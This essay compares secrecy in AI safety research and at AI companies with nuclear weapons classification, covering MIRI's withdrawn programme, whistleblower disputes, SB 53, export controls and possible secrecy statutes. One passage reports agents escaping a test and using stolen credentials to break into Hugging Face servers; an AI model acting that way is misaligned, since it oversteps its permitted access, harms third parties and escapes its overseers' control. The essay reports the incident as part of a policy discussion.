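In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to a classified programme with a known result is the research that MIRI began in 2017 and decided not to publish. In 2018, MIRI said its general aim was to find an alternative to the usual machine learning methods, with new foundations that would let people understand an AI's workings from the start.

In December 2020, Soares announced in "2020 Updates and Strategy" that this effort had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought the work had gone too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

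MIRI deserves some credit for telling its donors so plainly that a central project had failed, which institutes seldom do. Outsiders learned that the people with the strongest reasons to believe in the approach had given up on it, but not what the researchers had tried or why it had failed, so another group could spend three years on the same idea. When the Super failed, by contrast, everyone with the right clearance could find out that it needed too much tritium, and the designers knew what a better bomb would have to avoid.

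In January 2024 MIRI changed its strategy, putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and set out to persuade governments to agree to halt the development of AI more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers can examine these arguments, but if MIRI's pessimism rests partly on its own failed attempts, they have to take that part on trust.

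Weapons designers could also rely on a physical test. In November 1952, a test would show whether the new hydrogen bomb design worked, whatever its inventors thought of it. Tests also ended bad projects. A month after Castle Bravo, a Livermore test convinced the organisers that another bomb would not work, and they cancelled its test although the device was ready. A theory about how to align an AI that nobody has built has no such test yet, and waiting for one could be dangerous. Bravo was itself a test, and it harmed the islanders because of what the scientists did not yet know.

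Some safety research is easier to check. Researchers can test whether a method for detecting deception in today's models catches planted examples, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof. These checks cannot establish that the method will work on a far more capable system, or that the theorem is about the right problem. Researchers have to rely on expert judgement for these questions.

"TASTE" (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) examined how far experts agree on which safety research proposals are better. It used 92 pairs of proposals, with experts' labels for the better one in each pair, and tested how often AI models made the same choice. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

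That is much better than chance, but it is a weak basis for approving years of secret work on one person's opinion. The test also has limits, since experts may agree more about finished research than about proposals, and they can all agree and still be wrong. A group can't yet avoid the risk of leaks by asking an AI to review its work instead. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test has only 92 pairs, so scores from guessing would typically vary by about five percentage points, and even 60% is only just distinguishable from luck.

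### How a closed group comes to agree

Critics of secret research groups often accuse them of groupthink. Even clever and honest people can fall into it because of how their group chooses its members and answers its critics.

Suppose 30 out of 100 qualified researchers would find a research programme promising if it were sound, and 10 would if it were unsound. Anyone who polled the whole field could tell which was more likely. But an institute that hires ten people who find the programme promising will have ten believers in either case. Their agreement is no evidence that the programme is sound, although it may feel like strong support to each of them. The agreement will also last if those who develop doubts tend to leave.

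Shared premises make this worse, because extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one proposal in a pair really is better, and each reviewer has a 77% chance of choosing it. If three reviewers judge independently, the chance that a majority chooses correctly is

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.87.

With five reviewers, the chance is about 92%. If they all reason from the same premises and always agree, it stays at 77% however many there are. Secrecy makes this more likely, because someone who doubts that an idea is dangerous will see less reason to hide it and may seem riskier to tell.

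Finally, the group can always tell outside critics that they haven't seen the evidence. Critics can see it only if the group trusts them, and it may not trust people who disagree with it. Taylor's disputed account of MIRI describes some pressure to agree about when advanced AI would arrive. But MIRI's leaders abandoned their own main programme after about three years, which would have been difficult for a group completely controlled by groupthink.

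Governments can also take away critics' access to secret research. Oppenheimer, who had opposed building the hydrogen bomb quickly, lost his clearance, although Bethe kept his access to the work despite his doubts about the weapon.

Defenders of AI safety's norms have two good replies. The first is that researchers publish most AI safety work, so mistaken premises are also exposed to public criticism. Even MIRI kept publishing some of its mathematical research while keeping the rest secret. Nobody seems to have measured how much the field withholds, and outsiders would struggle to do so. Recent reports suggest that large companies have become more guarded, mainly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. OpenAI's dismissal of three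 safety researchers in October 2026, in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information, may make others more cautious. If more of the important research moves inside such companies, published work will become less representative of the field.

Defenders can also say, correctly, that a small group may invite critics it trusts, as Los Alamos did with Bethe and Fermi. But the choice of critic matters a great deal. Conjecture's suggested outside advisers were all researchers who already took the danger from advanced AI very seriously, so they might have found technical errors but missed a mistake in a premise they shared. A better panel would include someone who thinks the whole programme is probably misguided, and the group would have to let that person see everything.

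### Partial remedies

A research group that wants to keep an idea secret can still give outsiders some evidence about it. The simplest method is to let outside reviewers read the work under a confidentiality agreement and publish their verdict without the details. If the reviewers sign the verdict, the public knows which experts read the work and what they concluded. The verdict is more credible if there are several reviewers and if someone outside the group, perhaps a major donor, chooses at least one of them. But readers still cannot follow the reasoning, and a group may ignore good advice. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, who had full access to the secrets, opposed a crash programme to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, partly on technical grounds, but Truman overruled them three months later.

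The group can also publish a cryptographic commitment, a more careful version of the digital fingerprint that could protect a researcher's claim to priority. It takes a document *m*, adds a long random string *r*, and publishes the code

*c* = H(*r*, *m*).

H is the hash function that computes the fingerprint *c*. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same fingerprint. When the group later releases *m* and *r*, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the document existed when *c* appeared and hasn't been altered since. The random string *r* is essential for an idea hazard because, without it, an outsider could discover an idea that fits in one sentence by trying likely sentences until one produced *c*.

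A commitment doesn't show whether the document is correct, and it is easy to abuse. Four yes-or-no forecasts have only 16 possible combinations of answers, so a group could seal all 16 and later open only the one that came true. The group could prevent this by numbering its commitments publicly and promising to open every one by a fixed date. Researchers could also seal a description of what would count as failure before they start. If MIRI had done this in 2017, outsiders could have compared the results with the original standard, even if the research had stayed secret.

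Delayed publication is the only one of these remedies that eventually lets anyone check the work itself, but the check may come too late to influence a decision. Mark drafted his history of the early hydrogen bomb work in 1954, but Los Alamos did not issue an unclassified version until 1974. Even then, he hoped it would correct a widespread false impression. AI research moves so quickly that delaying publication of a training method by two or three years might remove most of the danger, but also most of the value of checking it.

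A group can sometimes also separate a harmless question from a secret project and let outsiders answer it openly, as Breit's work at Yale suggests. The table compares what people can prove with each remedy.

| Remedy | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers under confidentiality | Named experts read the work and reached a stated verdict | Whether their reasons were good, and who chose them |
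| Dated cryptographic commitment | The document existed by a certain date and has not changed | Whether it is correct, and what other documents the group sealed |
| Delayed publication | Whether the work is sound, as far as readers can test it | Whether an earlier check would have changed a decision |
| Separate open questions | Whether one part of the work is sound | Whether the secret parts are sound, and whether it was the right question |

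MIRI's abandoned programme would be a good trial case for delayed publication, because the institute no longer has a lead to protect and other researchers could learn from what went wrong. MIRI could first ask a few reviewers, including a sceptic, to read the records and identify anything that should stay private.

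## Whether legal backing for AI secrecy would remove the difference

Small groups such as MIRI had little besides trust to enforce secrecy. Large companies now do most of the work on the leading AI systems, and their employees sign contracts and can face lawsuits or prison for taking secrets. Governments have also begun to restrict what those companies release. If infohazard norms mainly lack the force and safeguards of law, these changes might supply both, but so far they have added much more force than safeguards.

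### Contracts and trade secrets

In a confidentiality agreement, an employee promises not to disclose what they learn at work, and the employer can sue if they do. The agreement binds only those who sign it, but trade secret law also applies to outsiders. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue anyone who obtains its secret through theft, bribery or a knowing breach of confidence. The company must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people don't know it. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking files about the company's AI computing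 systems.

Trade secret laws protect the owner's business, so they cover a harmless trick that saves money but may not cover a dangerous idea that nobody would pay for. The owner decides what to keep secret and may sell or publish it at any time. Unlike a classified memo, a trade secret needs no stated reason or release date, and it lasts as long as its owner can keep it secret.

Trade secret law also permits independent rediscovery, so a rival that works out the same training method by itself may use or publish it. The government, by contrast, can classify a nuclear discovery that an engineer makes in her own garage. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar people from working for competitors, so an AI researcher there can join a rival at once and take whatever she remembers with her.

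Companies may also withhold research because it would look bad. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. That October Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, had resigned. He wrote that the company was increasingly restricting what he could say in published research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes a *WIRED* report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about economic research with negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. These complaints come largely from people who left, and OpenAI may disagree with them. American officials are not allowed to classify information to prevent embarrassment,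 but no similar rule limits a company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity had made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. The company said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

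Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them involved no illegal conduct.

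Casey Newton pointed out in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signers gave few details. Their confidentiality agreements may have kept them from saying more, or they may have had little specific to report, and readers could not tell which. Goertzel had much the same difficulty in 2010 when he looked for MIRI's argument, although no contract restricted its disclosure.

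The law favored secrecy in this dispute, and contracts kept people quiet. A journalist, an angry public and employees willing to risk their savings brought about the remedy without needing a ruling from a court or regulator.

### The dismissals of October 2026

A later dispute at OpenAI concerned what safety staff may tell outside experts. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, another safety group, examine its records for six days. METR published a detailed report in late August, and on 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators wider access.

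On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

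The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak said a manager had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, without explaining what he had said or when. Nobody gave him anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he had heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

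Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, later asked IT to remove her access, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR, and METR declined to comment. So it remains unclear whether Korbak told the evaluator something he shouldn't have, or whether his contact with it led to the dismissals. OpenAI called its policies clear, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still developing them during the investigation. They asked it to set out how employees may work with outside groups. OpenAI could settle part of this dispute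 by publishing the policy passages it thinks they broke.

Government employees who lose their clearances have somewhat better protection. A 1995 executive order entitles them to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a panel. Courts seldom question the result, and Oppenheimer's hearing shows how badly such a process can go. Still, an employee in Korbak's position would at least receive written reasons and be able to respond to them.

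The dismissals may also affect people who had no part in the dispute. The three warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak, but a research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 31 October to protect whistleblowers.

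### California's whistleblower law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly meets the demands of the 2024 letter. It protects employees whose work at a leading AI developer includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, and the developer may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to prevent it.

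The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by an AI model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

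*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's whistleblower protections. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may have to rely on older laws that protect reports of illegal conduct.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked on safety, so they might well qualify for protection under SB 53, but the act does not protect disclosures to METR. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, made this point in comments quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also said this did not settle whether OpenAI had acted rightly. If the company had in fact dismissed the three for raising serious dangers internally,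 SB 53 might apply.

Bullock's reluctance is understandable, because a company could keep few secrets if each employee could choose which outsiders to tell. But an attorney general's office may not understand a technical warning as well as METR would. A legislature could name a few qualified evaluators as protected recipients, much as federal law lets intelligence staff take urgent complaints to an inspector general. Even then, the law would help only people who want to report a danger, and a researcher who thinks her employer is withholding a harmless idea would still have nowhere to appeal.

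### Aschenbrenner's case for stricter secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, thinks AI companies guard their ideas much too loosely. By his account, which the blogger thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*, the official reason for his firing was a leak. He had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, which he said was normal at the time. But he also said he was fired rather than warned because he had written a memo to the board about the company's poor security.

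In June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing that AI could surpass people within a few years and that the United States had to keep its lead over China. He worried about the theft of model weights, but thought the theft of ideas mattered more at that stage. Companies were discovering how to train models with far less computing power, and he estimated that stealing the key methods could be worth as much to a rival as having ten times as many computers. Hundreds of people knew these methods, and he thought the companies protected them about as well as an ordinary technology startup would.

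He wanted the government to help guard AI research the way it guards its most secret programmes. Researchers would need clearances and would work in rooms built to keep out eavesdroppers. Each would see only part of the work, and the NSA would test the defences. He expected the government to be running its own project by 2027 or 2028. That November, a commission advising the U.S. Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

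Aschenbrenner used Fermi's graphite measurement to show what secrecy could achieve, and wrote that keeping it secret had put the German project on a decisively wrong path. Park and colleagues disputed this account a few months later. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on it, but without his main historical example he has less evidence that protecting one idea can hold back a rival.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a more recent test. OpenAI released it in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to work through a problem in many steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability, together with a paper on its method. This was the sort of advance that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect, and a rival matched it in about four months. His supporters can answer that OpenAI gave away the most useful fact by showing that the approach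 worked, whereas a secret government project might have announced nothing. They can add that DeepSeek may have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleged.

But secrecy on that scale has risks too. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country that seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligent AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. If only people with clearances could examine the most advanced models, METR's investigators would also have needed the government's permission to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

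### Export controls and a secret framework

The American government has so far intervened mostly over finished models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

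These interventions show that the government can have legal power over companies without giving them much of a right to challenge it. The 2018 export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for court review of agency decisions, although a company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution.

Officials have also become more secretive about AI. In June the administration reportedly told a body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing its evaluations of what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). When officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, the White House would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The large companies had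 read it, but Stan (2026) found in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left out open-source developers.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's cyber office then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

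In its letter of 30 October, the office listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). The framework is seven pages long, and the office withheld it partly on national security grounds. Another 28 were messages to AI companies identifying "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The office said it had drawn these names from confidential customer lists.

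This is worse than ordinary classification by Thompson's standard, because the rules themselves are secret. But the Freedom of Information Act required the office to list every document it found, with a date and a legal ground for withholding it, and a judge can examine those grounds. Nobody can demand a similar list from a research group that withholds ideas by custom.

### Defining a secret AI idea

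Congress could go further and make certain AI ideas secret from their creation, as it did with nuclear weapons information in 1946, but it would first have to define them. Restricted Data is a fairly clear category because it concerns weapons and the production and use of a few materials. But AI research consists largely of statistics, computing and linear algebra, and the same methods that train a chatbot can help predict the shape of a protein.

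A statute could instead define the category by an idea's effect, such as any method that halves the computing power needed to train a leading model. But researchers often can't tell how well a method works at that scale until someone has trained a large model with it, and by then many colleagues may know about it. Alternatively, the statute could cover only work done on very large computers, which would be easy to enforce but would miss ideas that researchers first test on small ones.

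Reviewers would also make many mistakes because dangerous ideas are rare. Suppose researchers write 50,000 AI papers a year, of which 50 contain a dangerous idea. Reviewers who catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 2% of the rest would stop 45 dangerous papers and 999 harmless ones, so about 96% of the papers they held back would be harmless. The NSA could settle its disagreements with cryptographers amicably in part because it had only 46 papers to read.

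AI models add a difficulty that nuclear law never faced. If a student asked a public model for a faster training method and got a good one, the idea would be legally secret from that moment, and the student could break the law by showing it to a supervisor.

### Speech, open research and foreign staff

American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. They are less protective of people who have agreed to secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he had broken a promise to submit it for review, even though the government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. A statute could therefore bind researchers who accept clearances much more easily than it could bind a hobbyist who has signed nothing.

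Nobody knows how far the government may go in silencing a hobbyist, because it dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine, over an article on the hydrogen bomb, before an appeals court could rule. The question is also unsettled in cryptography. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the government could not constitutionally use its arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing ideas about codes. Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 because the rules required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

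An AI secrecy law would have a better chance in court if it covered only narrow technical details that clearly helped someone cause mass casualties. Most ideas that AI safety researchers withhold might instead speed up a general technology that might later become dangerous, and a judge could find that danger too remote to justify secrecy.

A statute would also conflict with a long-standing policy on university research. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985, states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control of such work under federal funding, the government is supposed to classify it. It may not restrict unclassified work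 of this kind unless a statute allows it.

The directive would not protect much of what the leading AI companies do, because it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, which companies ordinarily keep to themselves. Congress could also override it, and a president could revoke it. But it sets out a sensible choice for government-funded work, either to classify it, with the reasons and procedures this involves, or to leave it open. Informal pressure on university researchers to keep quiet about AI ideas would be the sort of middle course it is meant to rule out.

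Secrecy law would also exclude many of the people who do the research. The government normally grants clearances only to American citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from abroad have since become citizens, but a clearance requirement would probably exclude a large share of the others or delay their work for months. Export rules cause a similar problem, because telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology can count as exporting it, even inside the United States.

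The Manhattan Project also depended on foreigners, and Fermi was formally an enemy alien for much of 1942. The Army cleared many of them because it needed them and because their home countries had persecuted them or were at war with Germany. Not all AI researchers from China have similar grounds for being trusted, and those who didn't get clearances could take their skills home.

### What a statute could change

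Even a narrow statute could remove several differences between infohazard norms and state secrecy. It could specify what researchers must withhold, who decides and when the secrecy ends. Korbak could then demand written charges, and someone in Taylor's position could appeal to a person outside her institute. Congress could also give AI researchers these rights without making any idea secret, by requiring companies to give written reasons when they dismiss safety staff over confidential information. That would be easier to defend in court than a ban on publication, and the experience at OpenAI suggests it is more urgent.

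A statute would do much less to control the ideas themselves. American law cannot stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from rediscovering a training method, and the need for computing power is a weaker barrier than the need for plutonium. A tribunal would have no measurement like a neutron count for judging whether an insight was dangerous, so it would have to rely on the same divided experts that MIRI or Conjecture relies on. It would also have fewer critics to consult, because anyone who wanted to challenge those experts would first need a clearance.
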